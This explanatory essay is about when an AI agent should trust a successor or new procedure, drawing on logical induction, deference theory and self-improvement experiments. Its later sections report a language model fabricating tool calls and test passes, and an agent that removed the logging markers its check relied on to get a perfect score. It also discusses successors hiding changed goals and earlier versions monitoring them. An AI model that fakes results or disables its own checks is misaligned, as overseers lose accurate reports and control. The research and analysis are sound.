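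For a fallible candidate, let φₙ be the sentence "the candidate's answer to question n is right". The agent can write this sentence down from the candidate's code without running the code. Suppose the questions are mathematical and the candidate is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that no efficient strategy, even one that watches the market's prices, can pick out an infinite sequence of questions on which the candidate's success rate is different. Then another of the theorems implies that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.9. This is consistent with the Vingean principle, because the agent learns how far to trust the answers without predicting any of them.

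An inductor can come to trust a stronger formal system than the one its deductive process uses. Let T be any consistent system with a computable list of axioms, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The inductor's probability that T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. It also learns to distrust inconsistent systems, often long before anyone could find the contradiction. But its probability that its deductive process's own system is consistent, with no limit on the length of proofs, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The trust is inductive, like a mathematician's confidence in arithmetic after centuries without a contradiction.

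### Trust in later beliefs

The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's own future prices. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and let f(n) be a day later than n that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). Let δ₁, δ₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers. Finally, let p₁, p₂, … be rational probabilities, which may depend on prices up to day n in the same continuous way as a trader's strategy. Then

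Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) · Ind_δₙ( P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ ) ] ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ[ Ind_δₙ( P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ ) ].

Eₙ is the expected value under the inductor's beliefs on day n, and 1(φₙ) equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind_δ(x > p) equals 0 when x is at most p, rises linearly to 1 at x = p + δ, and stays at 1 for larger x. The sign ≳ₙ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

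If the inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it should already give the sentence at least about 95%, even if it now considers the sentence unlikely. If today's price on that supposition were well below 95 cents, a trader could profit by buying shares today that take effect only if the later price is above 95 cents, then selling them at that later price. A companion theorem states that today's probability for φₙ approaches the expected value of the later one, so an inductor does not expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction.

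In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe this as inductors' "strong trust" in their own reasoning. However, the theorem compares two products and allows an error that only shrinks over time. If the inductor considers it very unlikely that the later price will exceed pₙ, both products are close to zero, and the theorem hardly constrains what the inductor believes supposing the price does exceed pₙ. Trust is therefore weakest for surprising changes of mind, where an agent might need it most.

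### Why this trust avoids contradiction

By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof-based agent cannot prove that whatever it later proves will be true. An inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can profit without limit by betting that its later beliefs will be wrong, and it does this without proving that those beliefs will be true.

Self-referential sentences could still cause trouble, so the theorem uses a gradual switch. Let φₙ state that its own price on day f(n) will be below 0.5. For large n, that later price will be extremely close to 0.5. Today's price will also be about 0.5, so the inductor gives about even odds to the later price being 0.5 or higher.

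The inequality would fail if the gradual switch were replaced with a sharp one that equals 1 whenever the later price is at least 0.5. φₙ is false whenever the sharp switch is on, so the left side would be 0, while the right side would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the gradual switch and δ = 0.01, a later price of 0.5001 turns the switch on by only 1%, so the right side is at most 0.005, and it shrinks further as the price gets closer to 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later prices in general and still reject the later price of a sentence designed to make that price wrong.

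The continuity of the traders plays the same role in the market itself. Consider a sentence which states that its price *today* is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price would leave the market with no stable price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market settles there. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such sentences approaches the threshold they mention, whether that is 50 cents or 80 cents.

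### Guarantees without a deadline

All these theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, so they imply that the inductor's errors eventually become small, but not when. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can calculate in general how long the inductor may take to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every confidence level below 100%, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. Since the price of an unprovable sentence always settles below 100%, one could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that is below some level after the day calculated for that level. But no program can decide provability for a system that includes arithmetic.

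A logical inductor's early beliefs can also be almost arbitrary. It still counts as a logical inductor if every price on the 23rd day is set to zero, or if the prices on the first million days are replaced with nonsense, because the definition doesn't constrain prices on any finite set of days. An agent that will only ever answer 1,000 questions could therefore use a logical inductor whose prices are all nonsense for as long as the agent uses it.

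No sensible designer would ruin the prices on purpose, and the published algorithm behaves better than the definition requires, but this helps very little. Because the trading firm always gains less than $1 and never loses more than $2, a copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the first trader with a budget of $1, the limit is $12. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, it is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars, so a useful pattern that only this trader exploits could go uncorrected for an extremely long time.

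The simple mixture handles small starting weights much better. A procedure that started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹, the firm's weight for the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, would catch up with the incumbent after about 400 questions. This is possible because the mixture compares complete forecasts on settled questions, while an inductor has to resist every efficient strategy on every sentence of its language. Garrabrant and colleagues note that restricting the traders further, for instance to those that run in time n², would yield a faster but less capable inductor. They call their own algorithm impractical and value it as an account of what good reasoning about logic could mean. An agent that will face only a limited number of questions would do better with a mixture of a few well-chosen procedures.

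### Claims that nobody settles

A predictive record needs answers to compare with the predictions. In the simple mixture, a question that is never answered leaves the weights unchanged, however badly a procedure predicted it. An inductor can do somewhat better, because traders can profit from inconsistent prices even on claims that nobody will prove or refute. If exactly one of three claims must be true, their prices will eventually add up to about 1, often long before anyone knows which claim is true. Logic therefore ties unsettled claims to settled ones.

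But consistency leaves many prices undetermined. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles between 0 and 1, at a point that depends partly on arbitrary details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. Two inductors could disagree about such a sentence forever, and no further proof would show which was closer to the truth.

Late answers cause a similar problem. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of claims that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some very distant digit of π is even. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should give each claim a probability of 50%. The tenth cluster contains a billion claims. When the reasoner learns that they were all true, or all false, its record will look terrible even though its probabilities were reasonable.

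One of the theorems guarantees that an inductor's average error on a series of claims will approach zero if an efficient program can work out each answer before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next claim. This condition is demanding for an agent in the world. A candidate that forecasts tomorrow's weather meets it easily, but one that forecasts the effects of a policy over fifty years would have to make many forecasts before the first answer came in, and the same mistake could affect them all.

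### Traders as scientific theories

Some researchers see logical induction as a step towards a formal theory of science. In standard Bayesian reasoning, hypotheses compete for a fixed amount of probability, each must assign a probability to every observation, and the true hypothesis is assumed to be on the list from the start. Scientists rarely have such a list, and most of their work is thinking up new theories. A theory of the tides also need not predict anything about inheritance. The traders in logical induction resemble scientific theories in these respects. They enter the market over time, bet only where they predict a profit, and can be right about different subjects at once. One would have to adapt the market to predict a stream of observations as well as theorems, but the principle would be the same.

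Unlike science, logical induction gives a trader no credit for explaining what was already known. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it with general relativity, and they rightly counted the explanation as strong evidence for his theory. Giving a trader credit afterwards is difficult because its bets would have changed the prices, so one would have to rerun the whole market. Such credit also calls for caution, since the inventor of a theory may have tailored it to the known facts.

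Logical induction also has no way to modify traders. A trader may learn from its own trading history, but new traders come from a fixed list and start with a small weight, without inheriting any from earlier traders. By contrast, when scientists repair one mistake in a successful theory, the new version keeps most of the old one's credibility. This difference matters for an agent that improves its procedures step by step, because most of its candidates will be revisions of procedures it already trusts. Possible remedies are to let existing traders influence which new ones enter, transfer wealth to them, or invest in them.

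The simple mixture gives an idea of how much an agent could lose by transferring some of a trusted procedure's weight to a revised version. If it transfers half, the two start with equal weight, and the agent loses at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats if the revision is worthless. If it transfers 1%, it loses at most 0.01 nats, but a good revision takes longer to catch up. These losses add up over a series of revisions, so an agent that transfers a lot of weight to every new version faces much the same problem as one that runs many tests without an error budget.

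Wealth is also a poor measure of how true a trader's underlying model is, though it is a reasonable guide to how much the trader should influence prices. A trader can get rich by buying "A or B" and selling A whenever "A or B" is cheaper, without estimating how likely A or B is. If a good theory's wealth is split among ten nearly identical versions, each is as close to the truth as the original but has only a tenth of the wealth. A trader that disagrees with the market and turns out to be right earns more than an equally accurate trader that agreed with the market all along. In the published algorithm, the starting weights also depend on an arbitrary list.

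### From predictions to actions

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions. It does not choose which questions are worth thinking about, and it uses computing time on every trader in its list so far, whether or not the agent needs the answer.

Even in the simple mixture, a candidate that gradually gains influence on the agent's beliefs can start to affect its actions all at once. Suppose the agent always gives the answer it considers more likely. When the candidate answers yes and the incumbent no, the agent's probability for yes passes 50% only when the candidate's weight passes 3/7, or about 43%. The agent always gives the incumbent's answer until that point and the candidate's answer afterwards. It therefore adopts the candidate at a specific moment, on average after about 25 questions. This is a form of delegation, since the incumbent keeps running and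 the agent returns to it if the candidate's weight falls below 3/7 again.

The weights also don't reflect the resources a procedure uses or how serious its mistakes are. A candidate that is slightly better on a thousand trivial questions can outweigh an incumbent that is much better on the one question where a wrong answer would be disastrous.

The agent's actions can also determine which predictions it gets to check. Suppose the incumbent recommends one road to the city and the candidate another, and the agent starts by following the incumbent. It learns how long the incumbent's road takes, but doesn't learn whether the other would have been faster. The candidate then gains no weight even if its road is faster, and the agent will try that road only if it has some reason to risk a slower trip to find out.

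## Weighing a new procedure like any other source

An agent that compares expected utilities, unlike a mixture, considers the resources a procedure uses and the harm its mistakes do. It can then decide whether to adopt the procedure as it would make any other decision, such as whether to buy a tool or follow a friend's advice, and needs no special standard for reasoning procedures.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2013 paper on probabilistic reflection, defends this view in his Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He doubts that the problem deserves the attention MIRI gave it. He expects that a machine able to reason as well as a human would handle self-modification correctly, as a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty.

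### A successor's value as one more estimate

Christiano imagines an agent, A, that shares its designers' goal and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as they do. A is considering an outcome in which another agent, B, exists. B might be a new design, or A itself after more observations. A can estimate the expected utility of this outcome as it would any other quantity, without proving that everything B believes is true. If A's estimates are not predictably too high or too low, it will give B's existence the right weight, and if B has the same goal, A will usually find that B's existence is good.

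The same reasoning applies to caution. If A is calibrated and shares its designers' goal, it already balances reliability against speed as they would want, so they do not need to add a safety margin.

Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgement much as it treats the opinion of a wise peer, as possibly strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh. Suppose an agent discovers that it has been assigning a probability of 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50%". It has learned something it hadn't considered when it assigned that probability, so it can change its mind and believe the sentence. Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent that wants to accept whatever its successor proves, regardless of what else it knows. Christiano's agent has no such rule, so he doesn't see the theorem as a special obstacle.

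### The running example with higher stakes

Suppose that before the test, the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for its candidate. This is a uniform prior. After r right answers to n questions, the expected success rate is then

(r + 1) / (n + 2),

a formula called Laplace's rule of succession. For 90 right answers out of 100 it gives 91/102, or about 0.892. The incumbent's rate is 0.8, so the candidate should gain about 92 right answers over the next 1,000 questions, if it takes no more resources to run. There is still a probability of about 0.5% that the candidate is worse than the incumbent, but the expected gain already accounts for this.

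Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the candidate has a hidden fault that will at some point lose the agent 5,000. The expected loss is 50, so adopting the candidate is still worth about 42. If the fault would lose the agent 10,000, the expected loss is 100, and adoption is worth about −8. In the earlier version of the example, running the candidate used up 0.05 per question, or 50 over the series. If we include that, the agent should keep its incumbent even with the smaller fault.

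The calculation can also distinguish delegating to the candidate from replacing the incumbent with it. Suppose the agent keeps the incumbent ready and monitors the candidate, which subtracts 20 in total from the value of delegating but lets the agent stop half of all such faults before they do damage. If a fault would lose 10,000, delegating is worth 92 − 20 − 50 = 22, while replacing the incumbent outright would lose 8. The statistical tests don't distinguish between the two. After 100 questions, the test based on Hoeffding's inequality rejects this candidate and the betting test accepts it, however much a fault would lose.

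But the agent has to supply two numbers that its test did not measure. One is the prior, and a uniform prior is too optimistic if the candidate is only the best of many that the agent has tried. The other is the 1% chance that the candidate has a rare fault. If the fault affects one question in 1,000 on average, a test of 100 questions will miss it about 90% of the time, so a clean test barely changes the agent's estimate of that chance. Yet if the fault would cause a loss of 5,000, the agent should adopt the candidate when the chance is 1% and reject it when the chance is 2%.

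### Why Christiano does not demand extreme confidence

Some people would set a much higher standard, because an AI system might go through a very long series of changes. If one change in a million goes wrong, a billion changes will include about a thousand bad ones. Christiano considers such numbers misleading and thinks the relevant number of changes is at most in the tens. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system nearly 14 times as productive, and by then it is so much better at designing AI that it has made its earlier work obsolete.

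A system can also collect many small changes and install them together. Just before it installs a package that makes it 30% faster, it is working at 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the speed it could have, so waiting slows it down by less than a quarter. A package of a thousand small changes also carries less than a thousand times the risk of one, because related changes tend to fail together. Ordinary software releases combine many features this way, and they fail often, but far from always.

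Christiano worries most about faults that would leave the system behaving almost exactly as intended but slightly change what it is trying to achieve, because the system would then have a reason to hide the change. He expects designers to find this kind of fault much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Ordinary testing gives fairly high confidence about other faults, and an unexpected situation is unlikely to disable several supervisory systems at once. Earlier versions can also watch their successors at work. Even a successor that wanted to deceive them would have to calculate when deception was worthwhile, and they could monitor that calculation. When a change brings only a small gain, the old version can also follow the new one's arguments and judge its results.

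These are good reasons to stop thinking about billions of changes, but even tens of changes can require a lot of confidence in each one. If each of 20 changes has an independent 1% chance of a disastrous fault, the chance of at least one disaster is 18%. To keep that chance to 1%, the agent would have to reduce the risk of each change to about 0.05%. Christiano also points out that bugs are hardest to deal with when an adversary searches for them. He sees no real adversary in AI design, but the self-concealing fault that worries him most would create one.

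He also answers those who fear that careful developers will be too slow to compete. An AI that reasons as well as people can also assess and engineer reliable systems as well as people can, so developers could leave that work to it. Doing the work themselves would only give them an earlier start, and he suspects that they would gain little from it.

### Calibration about stronger minds

All of this assumes that the agent estimates a successor's value about as well as it estimates other things, which a critic can reasonably question. An agent can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about successors. If it makes a thousand ordinary estimates for every estimate about a successor, errors in the rare ones will hardly affect its record. It also gets little feedback on its estimates about successors, because by the Vingean principle it cannot check a stronger successor's actions one by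 one, and it seldom learns how the candidates it rejected would have turned out.

Human judgement is a poor standard here too, because people have no long record of predicting minds stronger than their own. An agent that matched its designers at estimating the value of such minds could share all their mistakes, and would then act on them faster.

Christiano concedes that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what that knowledge consists of. But he sees this as an open question about reasoning in general, which researchers would have to answer anyway to build a human-level reasoner. He thinks a special method for approving successors is promising only if it improves the agent's predictions.

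I think his reply is right about the form of the decision, because an agent that refuses every new procedure is also relying on an estimate that its current one is good enough. But the reply doesn't provide the estimate, and an agent with no good way to judge stronger minds isn't helped by learning that this is an ordinary judgement.

### When to take over an expert's opinion

Philosophers have worked out precisely what an agent must believe about an expert to defer to it, meaning to adopt its estimates or decisions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses "expert" for anything whose opinions deserve deference, including a better-informed person or the objective chances. A candidate reasoning procedure could be an expert too.

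Let π be the agent's probabilities and P the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. The best-known rule is the reflection principle. For every claim q and every set of probabilities ρ that the expert might have,

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

If the agent learns all the expert's probabilities and finds that the expert gives rain 70%, the agent should also give rain 70%.

The reflection principle is too strong for a modest expert, which is one that is not certain its own opinions are the expert opinions. Suppose there are two possible worlds, a and b, and the expert's probability for a is 0.7 in a and 0.4 in b. An agent that learns this probability is 0.7 can infer that the actual world is a, so it should be certain of a, but under the reflection principle its probability for a must be 0.7. Dorst and colleagues point out that an agent can obey the principle only if it is certain the expert is not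 modest. This matters for reasoners with limited computing power, which may not know exactly what their own probabilities are.

One repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning what its own opinions are. This principle, New Reflection, is consistent but too weak. Suppose there are two possible worlds, a and b, which the agent considers equally likely, and the expert gives whichever one is actual a probability of only 0.2. The agent satisfies New Reflection, because an expert that learned its own opinions could work out from them which world is actual. But if the agent lets this expert choose between a bet on a and a bet on b, each of which wins 1 if correct and loses 1 otherwise, the expert always picks the losing bet. The agent can expect to break even by choosing for itself.

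### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference in terms of decisions. An agent "values" an expert if, in every decision problem, it expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing any option itself. A decision problem is a finite set of options whose payoffs depend on which world is actual, and the expert uses the agent's payoffs when choosing. Suppose an expert assigns probability 0.9 to world *a* if *a* is actual, and 0.8 to world *b* if *b* is actual. This expert is modest, so the agent cannot reflect it. But an agent with even odds on the two worlds values this expert, whose opinions are closer to the truth than the agent's in both worlds.

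The matching condition on beliefs is total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E_π[ X | E_P[X] ≥ t ] ≥ t.

E_π is the agent's expected value and E_P is the expert's. If the agent learns only that the expert expects at least 850 right answers, the agent should also expect at least 850. It may expect more, which is why the condition allows for modest experts. In the last example, an agent becomes certain of *a* when it learns that the expert's probability for *a* is at least 0.9.

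Dorst and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of possible worlds, an agent values an expert if and only if it totally trusts that expert. Simple cases show why the two go together:

1. Suppose the agent totally trusts an expert that has to choose between options X and Y. Applied to the difference X − Y with t = 0, total trust implies that whenever the expert expects X to pay at least as much as Y, an agent that learns this will agree. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. The agent would therefore agree with either choice on learning of it, so it cannot expect to do better by always taking X or always taking Y.
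2. Suppose total trust fails, because the agent expects X to be only 9 when it learns that the expert's estimate is at least 10. Let the expert choose between X and a sure payment of 9.9. It takes X when its estimate is at least 10, and otherwise takes the payment. (If its estimate could fall between 9.9 and 10, the payment has to be closer to 10.) The agent expects this to bring less than 9.9 on average, so it would rather take the payment itself.

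Trusting the expert's probabilities is not enough. Dorst had earlier proposed a condition on probabilities alone, including conditional ones, and the 2021 paper gives a counterexample. An agent assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three worlds, and a bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. The expert satisfies the earlier condition and would accept the bet in all three worlds, but the agent expects it to lose 0.26. A candidate could therefore seem trustworthy on every yes-or-no claim and still make bad decisions when the stakes are unequal.

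An agent also totally trusts an expert exactly when it expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. Total trust matters further if the agent plans to replace its beliefs with the candidate's. If it does not value the candidate's beliefs, someone can offer it one set of options before the change and another after it, such that choosing what looks best each time guarantees an overall loss.

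However, the theorem doesn't answer the objection about calibration. Total trust describes the agent's opinion of the expert, so an agent can totally trust an expert who is unreliable.

### Trust on some questions only

An agent rarely needs to trust a candidate about everything. *Local Trust*, an online post that explains the same theory less formally, describes a weather forecaster whose forecast chance of rain is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. She is always right when she says 100% or 0%, and she is calibrated at 25%, but when she says 75%, it rains only 70% of the time. She says 100% on 1/15 of days, 75% on 1/3, 25% on 2/5 and 0% on 1/5, so it rains on 40% of days.

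Someone who knows this should not copy her 75%. But on the days when she says *at least* 75%, it rains 75% of the time, and the other thresholds are also met. Total trust therefore holds for bets on rain, and anyone whose only other guide is the 40% average should prefer her decisions to their own.

Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays $1 if it rains. Someone who relies on the 40% average never buys one and earns nothing. The forecaster buys a ticket whenever she says 75% or 100%, and earns 1.2 cents a day on average. Someone who hears her forecast and corrects it buys only when she says 100%, and earns about 1.9 cents a day. Total trust makes delegating to the expert better than ignoring her, but consulting her can be better still if it doesn't take too much time.

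Conversely, an agent can sensibly delegate to a procedure it doesn't fully trust. The overconfident candidate whose "99%" claims are right only 90% of the time would pay 95 cents for a ticket worth 90 cents, so the agent should not let it place bets. But if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, as in the running example, its overconfidence does no harm, and the agent can let it answer.

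### Candidates with other goals

The theorem assumes that the expert serves the agent's goals. A candidate may not, even if the agent wrote it. For example, it may have learned to score well on the test questions instead. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to experts whose goals differ from the agent's in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They consider an expert's accuracy, how well its goals match the agent's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it.

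They prove that valuing an expert in *every* decision problem requires near-perfect agreement. If the agent strictly prefers one act to another after learning the expert's beliefs and goals, the expert must have the same preference. The proof assumes the expert is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and the range of possible acts is rich enough. The result is a warning against replacing an agent's core, since the new core would make all later decisions, including unforeseen ones.

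For one known kind of decision, the requirements are much looser. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can decide for her after learning one of the two values that are not in the box. If he shared her goal, he would earn her about 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when he should not and sometimes leaves it closed when he should open it. This lowers her average to about 1.92, slightly less than she gets alone. If his bias were only 0.9 in either direction, he would make the same choices as someone who shared her goal, and she should delegate to him.

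Herrmann and colleagues compare the options with a score that combines the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones. The score gives the same verdict here, but it can be misleading, so it is safer to compare average payoffs directly. In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Bob, who dislikes risk, again learns one amount that it does not contain. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should pay him $50 to decide for her. But even someone with exactly her goals could use Bob's information to earn her only about $29 on average, so the fee is too high.

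A source's reach, meaning the range of options it has access to, can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice has access to three kinds of box and Bob has access to those three and two better ones. With the payoffs that Herrmann and colleagues chose, and if each available kind is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9. She should let him decide even if he charges 1. Similarly, a new reasoning procedure has greater reach if it can answer questions before the deadline that the current one could not. But greater reach may also expose the agent to worse options.

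The agent could learn by trial whether to delegate. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm that repeatedly made this choice came close to the best policy. They warn that learning by trial becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An agent that could lose 10,000 to a hidden fault cannot safely learn about it by trial, so it still depends on its estimate.

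### Trust between logical inductors

These results assume ideal reasoners that know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Demski and Anson Berns have been trying to extend the results to logical inductors, which lack that knowledge. According to *Abram Demski*, a page on the website of the research mentoring programme MATS, the aim is to determine when one inductor should trust another, where one represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other represents the progress of AI.

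The two theories already have something in common. If one multiplies both sides of the total trust condition by the probability that E_P[X] is at least t, the condition becomes

E_π[ X · 1(E_P[X] ≥ t) ] ≥ t · π(E_P[X] ≥ t),

where 1(…) is again 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has the same form. X is the truth of a single sentence, the expert is the inductor's own later self, and a gradual switch replaces the sharp condition.

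Trust in a different inductor is harder to justify. The argument for self-trust depends on a trader that can sell at the inductor's own later price, and no trader can sell at another inductor's price. Even if that other price is more accurate, the trader profits only once a proof settles the claim or the price in its own market moves to match.

Demski writes in *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) that he has concentrated on positive results and Berns on negative ones. The results are unpublished, and AI systems, mostly Claude Opus 4.8 with some help from GPT-5.5, produced much of the mathematics. Demski had Claude check the results in Lean, but at the time of writing he had read neither the Lean proofs nor the exact statements of the theorems. He and Berns had already found several large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expected more. He was working through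 the proofs to write them up. Until he or someone else has worked through them, the supposed theorems are best treated as conjectures.

Demski also lists limits that would remain even if every proof were correct. The model leaves out updateless decision theory and self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a prediction helps bring about what it predicts. It covers only outer alignment, the question of whether a system's training goal is the right one, so it doesn't address how a system could have the right training goal and still learn to pursue something else.

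## Whether success on tests carries over to later use

The candidate in the running example got 90 of 100 test questions right. Statistical tests, predictive records and estimates of expected utility all use such a score as evidence of how the candidate will do on later questions, but the score can mislead the agent in four ways. The agent may have picked the candidate because it happened to do well on these questions. The candidate may score well without doing what the agent wants. Later questions may differ from the test questions, sometimes because the agent adopted the candidate. And the candidate may have a fault too rare to appear in the test.

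### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Much of the evidence comes from one experiment, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the Gödel machine's proof requirement with benchmark scores. The system starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent studies a log of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. The language model never changes. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may later become a parent, even if it scores lower than its parent.

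The initial agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the initial agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%. The agents ran on language models from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures are useful for comparing agents within the experiment, but not for judging what AI can do now.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

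Suppose an agent writes 100 candidate procedures that are each right 80% of the time, the same as the incumbent, and tests each on 100 questions. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 44% chance that at least one gets 90 or more right. That candidate would probably get about 80 right on 100 new questions.

Something similar may have happened in the Polyglot experiment. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but it scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. The initial agent scored about 14% on both. With only 50 tasks, though, a 7-point drop could occur by chance, even without any selection.

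An error budget can account for the number of candidates, but only if the agent wrote each one without learning anything from the test questions. Reusing the questions breaks this condition. In an extreme case, the agent submits a list of 100 yes-or-no answers and learns its exact score. It then changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. After about 100 submissions it knows every answer, and it can write a candidate that scores 100% but is no better on any other question.

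Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, reduce this leak by telling the program that writes the candidates only which one, if any, the agent adopted. These decisions still reveal something about the test, but one can count the possible histories of decisions. Suppose each round has 8 candidates, and the agent has adopted 3 changes before round 10. There are 84 ways to choose the rounds in which it adopted them and 8³ = 512 ways to choose the candidates, so there are 43,008 possible histories. For any history fixed in advance, the candidates that follow from it do not depend on the test questions, so an ordinary statistical test is valid. Their method, REUSE, divides the error budget among all possible histories.

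This makes the test stricter, but the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories. Suppose the total budget is 5%, the test has 10,000 questions, and each candidate differs from the incumbent on a tenth of the questions. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest gain the test can reliably detect is about 1.2 points in round 1 and 2.2 points in round 10.

In an experiment comparing REUSE with existing methods, a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies patches of forest. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers judged the adopted changes on 50,000 other examples. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes were not real improvements, while REUSE adopted no such changes. But REUSE's final performance was only about as good as that of the best existing methods, so adopting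 those changes cannot have done much lasting harm.

REUSE also requires that the test set had no influence on the candidates from the start. A public benchmark can fail this condition if its tasks are in the language model's training data, which Zhang and colleagues consider likely for SWE-bench. The agent could find out how much of a gain is real by testing on a private set of new questions, as long as it uses that set only once.

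### A condition for reliable learning

An agent can also change which rules it can learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when such an agent can still learn reliably from limited data. Its answer uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of yes-or-no rules is. A family has a VC dimension of at least n if there is some set of n questions for which each possible pattern of answers matches some rule in the family.

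Suppose each question is a number between −1 and 1, and each rule answers yes when its own polynomial is positive at that number. If the polynomials have degree at most d, this family of rules has a VC dimension of d + 1. With d = 99, some rule in the family will fit whatever answers are given to 100 different questions. If coin tosses decided the answers to all questions, that rule would score 100% on those 100 and about 50% on new ones.

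Let G be the set of all rules that the agent could reach under its policy for accepting changes. The theorem states that rules in G are reliably learnable if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K for some finite number K.

Learning is reliable in this sense if, for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number of examples that brings the error rate of the learned rule within ε of the lowest in G, with probability at least 1 − δ. This number must not depend on where the examples come from. An agent fails this condition if it raises the degree of its polynomials, with no upper limit, whenever this improves the fit to its data. If the degree is fixed, the agent can change how it searches for a good polynomial without affecting whether the condition holds.

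Wang, Dorchen and Jin also propose a rule for accepting changes, called Two-Gate, though Cai and colleagues use that name for a different rule. The new version must belong to a family of limited VC dimension that the designers fixed before seeing the validation questions. Its error rate on those questions must also be at least 2v + τ lower than the current version's. Here v bounds the measurement error for every version in the family, and it is doubled because the two measured rates could be wrong in opposite directions. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the current version is wrong 20% of the time and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes. It may reuse the validation questions because v already covers every version it could reach.

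A real machine easily meets the condition on G. Programs of at most n bits form a family with a VC dimension of at most n, so any agent with a fixed amount of memory meets it. The size of the family matters much more. An agent whose changes amount to choosing 1,000 bits of a program, or about 125 characters of text, would need about 35,000 test questions to be 95% sure that every program it could write scores within 10 percentage points of its true success rate. These are worst-case figures, but Wang, Dorchen and Jin note that very flexible models often do well on new data anyway.

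### Passing the test without doing the task

More test questions do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind their agents. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote what looked like a call to a software tool and the tool's output, without using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed without running them.

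The researchers ran each agent on three tasks. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code added markers to the log. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score one point for avoiding such imitations and another for using tools every time it called the model.

In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, because it had disobeyed its instructions and removed the code that added the markers the test relied on. The model could still invent tool calls, but the test could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found this kind of cheating more common when the code was visible.

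A statistical gate would not have helped, because the agent would probably have kept its perfect score on any number of further tasks. A larger test would only have increased confidence in it. To find the fault, someone had to inspect the change or measure the invented tool calls in another way.

Defenders of testing can reply that the agent should never see the score that decides whether to keep a change. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way, AIDE², from the company Weco AI. Each agent tries to improve programs according to one score, and the system judges the agent by a second score, on data the agent does not see. In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

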